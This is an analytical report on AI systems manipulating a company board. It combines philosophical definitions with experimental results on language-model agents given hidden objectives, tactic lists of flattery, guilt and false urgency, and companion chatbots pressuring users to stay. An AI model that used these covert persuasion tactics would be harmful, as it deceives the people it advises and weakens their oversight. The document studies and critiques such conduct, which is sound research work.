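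To explain the difference, she adds the condition that manipulation makes people fall short of the ideals in ways that typically harm their own interests, or are likely to in the circumstances. She also suggests a simpler version, in which manipulation means making someone give in to a weakness. Flattery works on vanity, gullibility or insecurity, so the compliment would count as manipulation if it worked through the finance director's vanity. Barnhill treats plain lying as a separate kind of influence. On her account the lie is still wrong, but it is manipulation only if it also exploits something like an excessive fear of losing face.

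The condition about self-interest, like the test for outcome harm, works poorly for a board. Suppose the system truthfully tells a director that supporting a plan will secure her seat for another term, and she votes for it even though she thinks it is bad for the company. By Barnhill's test this is advice, as it was in Rove's case. But a director is supposed to serve other people's interests, so the appeal to private advantage corrupts her vote at least as much as flattery would.

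Manipulation doesn't have to serve the manipulator, either. In another of Barnhill's cases, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take his heart medicine. Barnhill counts this as manipulation, even though the patient benefits and the nurse has nothing obvious to gain. A definition that required selfishness would also be hard to apply to an AI system, which may have no interests of its own.

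None of the three messages puts much pressure on anyone, but a system could do so by raising the plan every morning until a tired director gave in. There might be nothing wrong with her beliefs or feelings, so nagging is a problem for Noggle's original theory. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) defends a later version, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or an act against one's own better judgement, like the tired director's. Cohen doubts that pressure always works this way. A director might sensibly give in because she decides that another argument is not worth her time.

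### Bypassing reason, or not caring about it

The common definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow if taken literally. It covers subliminal advertising and hypnosis, at least as films portray them, but excludes nearly everything that people ordinarily call manipulative. It may even exclude lies, because a director could reason perfectly well from a false report and conclude that the company must act. A looser definition, which counts any influence that is not itself a reason, is too broad, because anyone who dresses smartly for an interview would count as a manipulator.

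Later versions focus on how the influence relates to the person's reasons. Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, whether or not it bypasses the person's thinking. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators use people's ability to reason in order to undermine it. They lead people to do either something those people have no good reason to do, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The compliment could easily lead the finance director to do the second, approving a sound plan because she was pleased with herself.

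Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if they choose a method of getting another person to do, think or feel something and do not care whether the method reveals any reasons the person has to do so. The compliment is a clear case, because the system chose it for its effect on a proud person. Even if the director sees through the flattery, the system has still acted manipulatively.

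Klenk proposes testing whether the manipulator would have chosen the same method even if that method had revealed no reasons. This test is easier to run on software than on people. Engineers could give the system pairs of draft messages, one that explains the plan and one that only pleases the reader, and vary how likely each is to win approval. If the system always sends the draft more likely to win approval, it is indifferent to reasons.

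The apology could also fail the same test. A system that maximises the chance of approval would apologise to an angry director only if apologies worked on angry people. Its apology would then be manipulative on Klenk's definition, even though the plan really was open to change. Such a system does pose a risk, because it would reopen a plan only when doing so helped to get the plan approved.

Klenk accepts that his definition covers a great deal, including much ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. He avoids calling all of it wrong by treating "manipulation" as a neutral description, so a separate moral argument has to settle which cases are objectionable. The drawback is that calling something manipulation no longer implies, by itself, that it is wrong.

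### Seeking agreement or seeking an effect

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas drew a related distinction between communicative action, in which people try to reach an agreement that each accepts for reasons, and strategic action, in which a speaker tries to produce an effect on the listener and may conceal the attempt. In communicative action, a speaker implicitly claims to be saying something true, appropriate and sincere, and the listener may challenge any of these claims. The compliment is true and might be appropriate, but it is not sincere, because the system presents it as recognition while using it to influence the decision-maker.

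Dönmez and Falenska apply Habermas's theory to language models in *I understand your perspective* (2026). They took posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and had three older models write replies. They used classifiers to look for signs of nine social purposes, such as sharing knowledge, conferring status and expressing trust. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often by opening with a phrase like the paper's title. In the human comments that had changed a poster's mind, expressing trust was the second rarest of the nine purposes.

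Crowdworkers compared the models' replies with those successful human comments, and in 83% of cases they judged the model's reply more likely to change the poster's view. The posters never saw the models' replies, so this shows what onlookers expected to persuade them, not whether it did. The classifiers are limited too, because they detect wording, which does not show whether a reply is meant to win agreement or to produce an effect. The head of operations has the same difficulty with the apology. She will learn more by raising an objection and seeing whether the plan changes.

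### Where the accounts divide

The table shows whether each message counts as manipulation on each account.

| Account | The apology | The compliment | The lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless she sees why the system chose it | Yes, if the directors believe it |
| Faulty state of mind | No | Only if her record is irrelevant to the plan | Yes |
| Playing on a weakness | No | Yes, if it works through vanity | Only if it exploits a weakness; otherwise it is plain lying |
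| Carelessness about reasons | Not if the system apologised to bring out her reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Seeking an effect instead of agreement | Not if the plan is really open to change | Yes | Yes |

Each account of what is wrong with the compliment suggests a different remedy. If the problem is hidden influence, the system could fix it by telling the director why it praised her. If the problem is carelessness about reasons, telling her would not be enough, and the developers would have to change how the system chooses its messages. If the problem is that the compliment draws her attention to something irrelevant, someone has to judge whether each remark bears on the plan, which requires knowing both the plan and the director.

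Some philosophers doubt that any definition will fit every case. Cohen regards manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness, being hard to see through and treating a person like a mechanism to operate. An act can have more or fewer of these features, so the lie would be close to the centre of the cluster and the compliment nearer the edge. Barnhill has suggested elsewhere that applied ethicists should identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. For the compliment, the suspect feature is that the system chose a true remark for a reason unconnected with the plan.

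### When an emotion fits the facts

One objection to much of this reasoning is that it seems to treat emotion as harmful to good judgement, when emotions can be fitting responses to facts. Anger is fitting when someone has behaved unfairly, fear when there is danger, and pride when a person has achieved something. A director who felt nothing about laying off 200 people would arguably understand the plan less well than one who was troubled by it. An appeal to emotion can therefore improve a decision, and if a rule restricted the system to figures, the board would miss something relevant.

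Noggle's theory already allows for this. In his example, someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this "non-rational counselling" and does not regard it as manipulation. Barnhill makes the same point with two cases. In one, a father who objects to the cost of his daughter's holiday tells her instead that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. In the other, he tells her that she was wrong to embezzle money, and she returns it out of guilt. Only the first is manipulation, because he thinks her guilt is unwarranted in that case but not in the other.

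The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that accepting some appeals to emotion as rational still leaves open which appeals are manipulative. Whether the emotion fits the facts is a large part of the answer, but to support a decision, the emotion must also concern something relevant to that decision. The finance director's pride fits her record perfectly, but that record doesn't show whether the investment will pay off.

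Suppose instead that a rival really has adopted a similar plan and is taking the company's customers. Fear for the company's sales would then meet both conditions, because it would fit the facts and be relevant to the vote. The directors might also fear looking foolish in front of their peers. That fear could be just as realistic, but it concerns their own standing, which the company did not appoint them to protect. The system could report the rival's results without doing anything wrong. If it added that other boards had begun to gossip about this one, it would be using the directors' concern for status, even if the gossip was real.

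Philosophers also disagree about how to judge whether an emotion fits the situation. Noggle's original theory uses the influencer's own standards, while others use the facts. The choice matters when an AI system makes an honest mistake. If it overestimated the danger from the rival and frightened the board, it would not be manipulating them by its own standards, but it might be by the standard of the facts. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter condition for democratic debate, that persuaders should not appeal to emotions they do not share. Applied literally, this would stop a system without feelings from making any emotional appeal, including an accurate description of what the layoffs would do to people.

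### Manipulation without intent

Most of these accounts assume that the manipulator is trying to achieve something. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, describes Noggle's theory as centred on the influencer. Such a theory is hard to apply to an influencer that may have no standards for what people ought to believe or feel, because without such standards it cannot intend people to fall short of them.

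Even among people, the intention to manipulate does not have to be conscious. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem meant to make them feel guilty, and they do. Joan has never consciously intended this, so if she is manipulating her relatives, a manipulator does not need a plan that she could describe.

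The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the question to software. An algorithm might test many versions of a website and keep those that make people buy more or stay longer. The resulting site could have features that would clearly be manipulative if a human designer had chosen them on purpose.

The same could happen with the compliment. Imagine two systems that send it in the same words. One has an emotion model that marks the finance director as proud, and a rule that links pride to praise. The other has neither, but its developers rewarded it for winning approval in thousands of practice conversations, and it has come to praise people who write as she does. The compliment affects her in the same way whichever system sends it.

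One response is that manipulation needs no intention, so both systems manipulate the director. This view focuses on what happens to her, but on its own it would also count a sunny morning that put her in a good mood as manipulation. The opposite response is that only a being with intentions can manipulate, so neither system does. Developers could then escape the charge by relying on training to produce tactics they would be ashamed to write down. Other philosophers compromise by saying that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like". That may be correct, but it leaves open how seriously to take such influence.

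Two further answers give an investigator something to examine. Klenk's definition depends on whether the system considers the person's reasons at all when it chooses messages, which an investigator can study without deciding whether the system has a mind. An influence could also count as manipulative because the designers took too little care to prevent it. If they rewarded the system only for approvals and never checked how it got them, they gave it an incentive to flatter, whatever they intended. Unlike the others, this answer identifies someone to hold responsible.

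Klenk goes further and suggests that machines may be able to influence people only by manipulating them. In 2021 he argued that most AI systems could not grasp causation, let alone what makes one thing a reason for another, and so might be unable to aim at revealing reasons. Current systems can explain causes and criticise arguments well enough to make that premise doubtful. His worry still applies in a different form, because a system that can give excellent reasons for a plan may not choose its messages to reveal those reasons. The prototype *MA2P*, for example, picks the strategy that has succeeded most often. A developer could require every message to include something relevant to the plan, but the system might then add a relevant fact to the same flattery.

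### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues, building on a 2024 taxonomy by El-Sayed and others, distinguish process harm, which lies in how a person is influenced, from outcome harm, which lies in the resulting choice. This distinction is useful whichever definition of manipulation is right. A bad result counts as outcome harm only if manipulation caused it. If the apology leads to an honest discussion and the board still approves a bad plan, there is no outcome harm.

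Failed attempts are harder to classify. For Barnhill, "manipulate" implies success, so a compliment that leaves the director unmoved has not manipulated her. Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should look for attempts because these can harm people whether or not they succeed. They also have a practical reason, which is that before a model's release, developers can observe its behavior much more reliably than they can predict its effects on users. The EU's AI Act sets a narrower test based on significant harm.

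Separating the two harms also helps with a broader dispute about why manipulation is bad. Susser and colleagues acknowledge that online manipulation can cost people money, but they think the deeper harm is to autonomy, a person's capacity to make her own choices. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) argues that two rival moral traditions can both condemn manipulation. Followers of Kant object that it insults people's dignity and deprives them of agency. Those who care about welfare object that it replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives.

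The welfare argument is weaker in a boardroom, where the directors decide mostly for other people and the system may have more information about the plan than they do. The Kantian argument does not depend on who is better informed, so it applies to the directors as much as to anyone else.

### Manipulating a board into a good decision

If only outcomes mattered, a sufficiently accurate system ought to manipulate its board. In an invented example, good plans earn £10 million, bad plans lose £10 million, and 80% of the system's plans are good. After honest discussion, the board approves 60% of the good plans and 20% of the bad ones. If the system manipulates the board, it approves 90% of both.

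Honest discussion: 0.8 × 0.6 × £10m − 0.2 × 0.2 × £10m = £4.4m per plan

Manipulation: 0.8 × 0.9 × £10m − 0.2 × 0.9 × £10m = £5.4m per plan

Manipulation earns an extra £1 million per plan. It is more profitable whenever more than 70% of the system's plans are good. If a bad plan loses three times as much as a good one earns, that threshold rises to 87.5%. A manipulated board would struggle to tell whether the system met either threshold, and a system that overrated its plans would also overrate its right to push them through. This argument against manipulation rests on outcomes alone, and it loses its force if somebody else can show that the system is reliable.

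Most philosophers think manipulation is wrong "pro tanto", which means that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may well be justified, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help. Few philosophers accept the stricter view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences, which would forbid an interrogator from tricking a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

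Others think the presumption against manipulation can disappear, for example when a chess player sets a trap. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because people constantly use small non-rational influences to calm one another's insecurities and make social life easier. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually leaves people free to choose, and that someone who values autonomy would not reject all of it, since romance would be impossible without some. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is never wrong in itself, and that wrongful cases are wrong because they violate some other right.

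These arguments make a good case for tolerating compliments in general, but a weaker one for this compliment. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it breaks the terms of a relationship. Praise for the finance director's foresight would be harmless at her retirement party, but in the boardroom the system is there to help her judge the plan, and it is using praise to make her judge the plan less carefully. Even Gibert could object to that, if directors have a right to candid advice. This leaves open whether directors could waive such a right by agreeing to emotional appeals in advance.

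The usual justifications also depend on having no honest alternative. The interrogator has little time and a prisoner who will not listen to reason. But a system with a good plan can normally show its figures, answer questions and accept amendments, as it does in the apology. If the directors still say no, they may be mistaken, but the company appointed them to make that decision.

Manipulation can also do harm after the vote, even when the decision was good. A board has to supervise the plan it approves and stop it if conditions change. A director who approved a plan because she was convinced that demand would grow will know to reconsider if demand falls, but one who approved it because the system appealed to her pride in her foresight has no such sign to watch for and may find it harder to admit that she was wrong.

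## What controlled experiments have found

Controlled experiments provide fairly strong evidence that an AI system with a hidden objective can influence people's decisions. These experiments randomly assign people to systems with different instructions and compare the choices people make. There is little evidence about appeals to pride and status, or about effects on managers.

### A hidden objective against a neutral assistant

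In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three imaginary decisions each. About half chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. The rest chose ways of handling an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. For each decision, the researchers designed one option to be the best and three to be harmful. Among the products, one harmful option resembled an online scam, one exceeded the buyer's budget, and one was cheap at first but came with a costly subscription. Participants rated the options out of ten, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

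The researchers built three agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave each the participant's scores on a short personality test. They told the neutral agent to serve the user's interests. They gave the manipulative agent a hidden objective to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. It earned 100 points for that option, 50 for any other harmful one and none for the best one. Before each reply, it had to reason about the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions, and about any weaknesses that might come with the user's personality. The third agent had the same instructions plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and false urgency.

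| Decisions that shifted | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, harmful shift | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Products, beneficial shift | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems, harmful shift | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems, beneficial shift | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. The abstract reports higher rates of harmful product shifts, 35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the plain manipulative one, but only the figures in the detailed results add up to 100% with the other outcomes.

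Giving the agent a hidden objective roughly doubled harmful shifts in decisions about products and tripled them in decisions about emotional problems. Some of these shifts were less serious than they sound, because the researchers also counted moves from one harmful option to another. The neutral agent's 28% measures how much people's ratings moved without a hidden objective. Still, the gap of about 30 percentage points in both kinds of decision is too large to attribute to chance.

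The list of tactics made almost no difference, but GPT-4o may hardly have needed it. Both manipulative agents had instructions to reason about the user's emotions and weaknesses, so comparing them tests only the value of the list and does not show that psychological technique is useless to a persuader. Measuring the value of an emotion model would have required another agent with the same hidden objective and no instruction to consider feelings.

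The agent with the list used charm, the category that covered excessive praise, in about 14% of its replies about products and 15% of its replies about emotional problems. It used guilt trips less often, in 2% and 5%. It most often linked the hidden option with pleasant feelings. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether any of these replies influenced people more than the others did.

Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts when choosing products. That would matter to a designer who hoped to exploit insecurity, but self-esteem was one of more than 20 personal factors analyzed. The result was also only modestly significant, and it did not recur when participants made choices about emotional problems.

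Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. When asked a general question about their impressions, 5 of the 38 people who chose products with the plain manipulative agent mentioned signs of influence, as did 11 of the 38 whose agent had the list of tactics. Nobody with the neutral agent did. The list may have made the agent's influence easier to notice without making the agent more effective, although the difference between 5 and 11 could be due to chance.

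### Policy, money and health

Akbulut and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and used a more recent model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between a safe and a risky investment fund, or a choice between two health supplements. A third read a one-sided set of cards, and the rest talked to the model for at least five turns.

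In one version of the conversation, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. In the other, they also told it to use particular manipulative cues. They then recorded whether people who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of a 0–100 scale, and whether people who were already neutral or favourable moved at least half of the remaining distance towards full agreement.

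The results are reported as odds ratios. In the investment task, 327 of the 502 people who started on the other side (65%) switched after talking to the model instructed to manipulate them, compared with 153 of the 435 who read the cards (35%).

Odds ratio = (327 / 175) ÷ (153 / 282) = 3.44

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio makes the effect look larger than the percentages do. These were 65% and 35%, so the model made a switch a little under twice as common. In each cell of the table below, the first number is for the model instructed to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a covert goal. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically different from the effect of the cards.

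| Outcome | Policy | Investment | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Became more convinced | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Agreed to a further step, such as signing a petition or seeing an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or risked bonus money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

The model changed people's beliefs much more than their actions. In the investment task, 62% of people staked their bonus on their chosen strategy after talking to the model instructed to manipulate them, compared with 52% of those who read the cards. A company that wants a director's signature is seeking an action, so the smaller effect on actions is probably the better guide.

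The health results were weak, and fewer people became more convinced after a conversation with only a covert goal than after reading the cards. Participants found the model repetitive and unhelpful on health, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. The cards were also unusually persuasive in that task because they were presented as reviews from other users. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in the UK or the US. On policy and health, they were more willing to take a further step or commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced. A company could not safely assume that a system tested on managers in one country would have the same influence on managers in another.

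The cards are a weak comparison for measuring manipulation because nobody in the study talked to an honest assistant. Part of the large effect on investments may therefore come from conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking to the model helped people engage with the technical details. Neither fund was the right answer, so switching was not necessarily a mistake. Sabour and colleagues' experiment is much smaller and uses imaginary purchases, but it includes a neutral assistant and a known best option.

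### Cues and success

Akbulut and colleagues also used another language model to check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate people and in 8.8% when it was given only a covert goal.

The number of manipulative cues a system uses is a poor predictor of how far it will change people's minds. The model instructed to manipulate used more than three times as many cues as the model given only a covert goal, but it did not win over many more people on policy. It had only a slight advantage on investments, where the researchers did not count cues. The difference was larger on health, where 55% of people changed sides with the model instructed to manipulate and 41% with the model given only a covert goal.

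Individual cues also differed in how they related to belief change. Participants were more likely to change their beliefs when the model blamed or disparaged a group of people, or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and no cue was significantly associated with what people did. These correlations do not show that fear backfires, because the model may have used it more on people who were already resisting.

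For a board, the link with doubt is the most troubling of these results. A system could use that cue by hinting to the directors that their finance team was hiding something, and the finance team is one of the groups best able to find a flaw in the system's plan.

The remaining cues were casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. None of the eight cues is an appeal to pride or status. A hint that the other directors find someone timid might count as pressure to conform, but true praise for the finance director's foresight would not match any of them. The 8.8% figure therefore leaves out the kind of manipulation that an emotion model would make easiest.

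The labels are uncertain. The model that checked for cues was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on harder ones. On a small sample of the harder ones, experts' labels agreed only weakly with the model's and no better than chance with laypeople's. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the cue rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. This increase is a reason to distrust persuasion tests that rely on simulated listeners, such as the one for *MA2P*.

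### Whether it helps to know the listener

An emotion model is a form of personalisation, and researchers disagree about how much personalisation adds to persuasion. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) used generative AI to tailor messages to people's psychological profiles and found these significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had facts about the person it was debating, such as age, education and politics. Without those facts, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

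In much larger experiments on political persuasion, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation had only small effects and that the amount of factual information in the model's replies mattered more. Other experiments with voters in the US, Canada and Poland also found that AI systems persuaded people by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the studies disagree partly because each team meant something different by personalisation. It could mean fitting a message to an extravert, telling a debate opponent a voter's age and party, or giving a chatbot a file on someone's attitudes. Adding a profile may also improve an advertisement more than a conversation, because an advertisement has to be tailored in advance, whereas any chatbot can respond to what a person has just told it. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because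 an earlier study by Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found that single messages tailored to their readers were no more persuasive than messages for a general audience.

The kind of information a system has about people probably matters too. In the game MindGames, o3 won more often when it had survey answers about what people wanted from the policies under discussion. A system trying to persuade a company director can use her goals for the company much more than her age or extraversion score, because those goals bear directly on whether she will accept a plan.

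None of these experiments tests whether it helps to track emotions, which, unlike personality and age, can change during a conversation. Sabour and colleagues' agents reasoned about emotions, but all of them, including the neutral one, also had the participant's personality scores, so the experiment cannot show what either kind of information added.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies in which emotional messages from language models appeared less persuasive than messages built on logical reasoning. If that holds for directors, a system might persuade them less by appealing to their feelings than by presenting its figures.

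However, models asked for an emotional or a rational argument still mix the two kinds of language. In *Mind What You Ask For*, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2025) asked twelve older models for both kinds of argument on subjects such as the death penalty and counted different kinds of words in the replies. The emotional arguments contained more emotional language, but also more words connected with thinking, such as words expressing insight. Angry words were more common in the rational arguments. The study measured only wording, not the arguments' effect on people, but it suggests that a company could not keep anger out of a system's messages just by telling it to be rational.

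Persuasion that relies on factual claims can mislead too. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A board that asked its system to leave out compliments and stick to the evidence might receive a long, dense paper with errors that no director had time to find.

### Curiosity and anger at the moment of leaving

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, come closer to testing separate emotions, though in a setting very different from business decision-making. They studied how chatbots on companion apps, which offer them as friends, partners or sources of support, reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user and sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to delay the user's departure,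 for example by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer. The sixth app, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies.

The researchers then tested such replies in their own chatbot. After a 15-minute conversation, 1,161 Americans sent a farewell and received either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them for any extra time but did not tell them in advance.

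After the plain goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. After the most effective reply, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing," they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other manipulative replies, one of which had the companion grab the user by the arm, kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. Part of the best reply's advantage comes from its wording, because people have to stay for at least another turn to hear the one more thing.

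Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why people who received manipulative replies sent more messages and wrote more words, but not how long they stayed, which fits a pattern of quick retorts. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. The evidence from these ratings is weaker than the rest because people gave them after the conversation ended, and staying longer may have affected what they remembered.

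Staying in a conversation also doesn't mean agreeing. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they were leaving. Many stayed only to be polite. An angry director who writes back four times gives the system more data for its emotion model, but she may be less likely to approve the plan than when she started.

De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to have little effect, because it usually depends on an established relationship and their participants had only just met the chatbot. In a follow-up with another 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. Curiosity therefore seems to work with very little rapport, but neither experiment shows how guilt might affect a manager who has worked with the same system for a year.

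In a last experiment, the researchers showed 1,137 people one of the replies each and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 for a neutral reply, 70 for one that pleaded with the user to stay and 74 for one that described grabbing the user's arm. The promise of one more thing scored 43, even though people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that judged tactics only by attention and complaints would probably keep that promise and drop the pleading.

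Recognising manipulation may give people some defence against it. According to the abstract of a talk by De Freitas in August 2026, part of the HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* series, curiosity does less to keep people talking when they perceive an intention to manipulate them, but the abstract gives no figures. The same might be true of a director who realised that a system kept promising one more number at the next meeting to keep them engaged.

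### Managers and the quality of judgement

Experiments with managers are scarce. José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders described one in Harvard Business Review in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead, then reconsidered after either consulting ChatGPT or discussing the question with peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the managers who talked to peers. Talking to peers made managers more cautious.

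The experiment did not test manipulation, because nobody had given ChatGPT a hidden objective or told it to flatter anyone. It does suggest that a system can make managers overconfident just by answering their questions, and that colleagues can limit that confidence. The finding about accuracy is less certain, because everyone forecast the same company's shares. Whether optimism counted as a mistake therefore depended heavily on how those shares happened to perform.

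Marusich and colleagues asked 320 online participants, rather than managers, to make 20 judgements each about whether a student would pass a course or whether somebody earned more than a certain amount. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. After each judgement, they learned whether they had been right.

The researchers found no clear change in people's accuracy from persuasive explanations, which they had expected to reduce it. People followed the model more often when its predictions came with explanations, whether the predictions were right or wrong. Further analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations might have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers had not planned that analysis, so later work would need to confirm the result.

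People could rely on a system more without their accuracy changing noticeably. This could happen if the system were right 70% of the time, close to GPT-4o's accuracy on these tasks, and an explanation made people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it was right or wrong.

Change in accuracy = 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2 percentage points

An experiment with 40 people per group could easily miss a change that small. If the system were right only 40% of the time, the same extra trust would lower accuracy by 1 point. A persuasive explanation of this kind doesn't help people decide when to trust the system, which is what a board most needs to know about a plan. The participants also got immediate feedback on every judgement, whereas a board may wait years to learn whether it was right to approve a reorganisation.

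No persuader in either experiment was instructed to work on anyone's feelings. The managers had expertise but did not face a manipulative system, while the other studies tested manipulative systems on people with no particular expertise. A study of Boston Consulting Group consultants, covered with the workplace evidence, looks at what happens when professionals challenge a model's answers.

### From one stranger to six directors

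Participants in these experiments had few ways to check what a system told them. Sabour and colleagues used unbranded products that did not exist. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds, supplements and charities, and in the policy task they stopped people from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the charities up. A director can read the contract, call a supplier or ask the finance team to rebuild the cost model, which should make a false claim much less effective. Checking protects her less against praise, because the facts behind a compliment may be true.

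The stakes were also small. Nobody lost a job or had to defend a decision in public, and the largest real incentive in the investment task was a bonus of about a dollar. Higher stakes might make people more careful, but they might also strengthen appeals to status, since a director could lose her reputation among people she will meet again. Ethics rules limit how far researchers can test this. Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions and explained the deception to all participants afterwards.

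Group decisions could make the effect of a manipulative system either larger or smaller. Suppose all six directors start out against a plan, which passes if at least five of them, including the chairman, change their minds. If each director changes sides independently with probability p, the chance that the plan passes is:

P(pass) = p⁶ + 5p⁵(1 − p)

The plan passes about 2% of the time at the 35% rate for people who read the investment cards, and about 28% of the time at the 65% rate for people who talked to the model instructed to manipulate. Because the voting rule is demanding, a rate less than twice as high makes approval more than ten times as likely.

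But a director who noticed the influence could warn the others. If each of the six directors were as likely to notice it as the people who chose products in Sabour and colleagues' study, at least one would notice 57% of the time with the plain manipulative agent and 87% of the time with the one that used listed tactics. Both calculations treat the directors as independent, but real colleagues influence one another. A trusted chairman whom the system had already persuaded might sway the others more effectively than the system could.

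The effects could also weaken or strengthen over time. These experiments measured people's choices straight after one session, so they do not show whether the effects would last until a vote the following week. A night's sleep and a conversation with a sceptical colleague might undo much of the damage. But a system that dealt with the same manager every week would have many chances to learn what worked on her. Sabour and colleagues found a slight rise in harmful shifts as people moved through three emotional problems, but it was not statistically significant, and three decisions in an hour are weak evidence of what would happen over a year.

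A direct test would give all managers the same plan, facts and AI system, with the same objective, and vary only whether the system could estimate their emotions and act on them. If boards approved plans at the two rates in the earlier invented example, 52.5% and 43.5%, and each board could take part only once, the test would need about 480 boards in each group, or 5,760 directors in total at six per board.

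## What has been observed in workplaces and products

Workplace studies can cover senior people, real stakes and long periods, which the experiments did not. They are weaker evidence of cause, because nobody randomly assigns compliments to executives or products to companies. The study closest to the case of a flattered board follows chief executives whose colleagues praised them. It involves no AI, but it gives a baseline for what a flattering AI system might do to a manager over several years.

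### Chief executives and their flatterers

In *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies in January 2001, and 572 replied. The researchers kept 451, excluding those who left within three years and those whose outside directors sent too few answers. They also heard from 3,135 directors and senior managers who dealt with these chief executives and might have had reason to flatter them. Few were the executives' own subordinates.

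The questionnaire asked people how often in the past year they had complimented the chief executive in a way that slightly exaggerated his or her insight on a strategic issue. The average answer was 3.64 times, and it was 3.31 times for voicing agreement they did not fully feel. The chief executives' own counts of compliments closely matched those of the people who gave them, so faulty memory is unlikely to explain the results.

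The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing each executive's rating of their own strategic judgement and leadership with the average rating from colleagues. Executives who received more flattery were more overconfident. When their companies fell behind competitors, overconfident executives changed strategy less over the next two years. A change of strategy meant a shift in how the company divided its spending, how much it borrowed or how many kinds of product it sold.

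In simple correlations, flattery was modestly related to overconfidence (0.24) and to later change in strategy (−0.29), accounting for about 6% and 8% of the variation. The estimated effect on dismissal was larger. At companies that were performing poorly, flattery one standard deviation above the average raised an executive's likelihood of dismissal by 64%, so a 10% risk would become about 16%. That estimate depends on each step from flattery to overconfidence, unchanged strategy, continued poor results and finally dismissal, so an error at any step would affect it.

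To test whether flattered executives had heard less bad news, Park and colleagues counted how often co-workers had given them negative information about performance, competitors and the progress of the strategy. The counts had no significant relation to flattery, so the executives apparently received the bad news but gave it less weight. If the same holds for AI, requiring a system to report every risk in its plan would not cancel the effect of its compliments.

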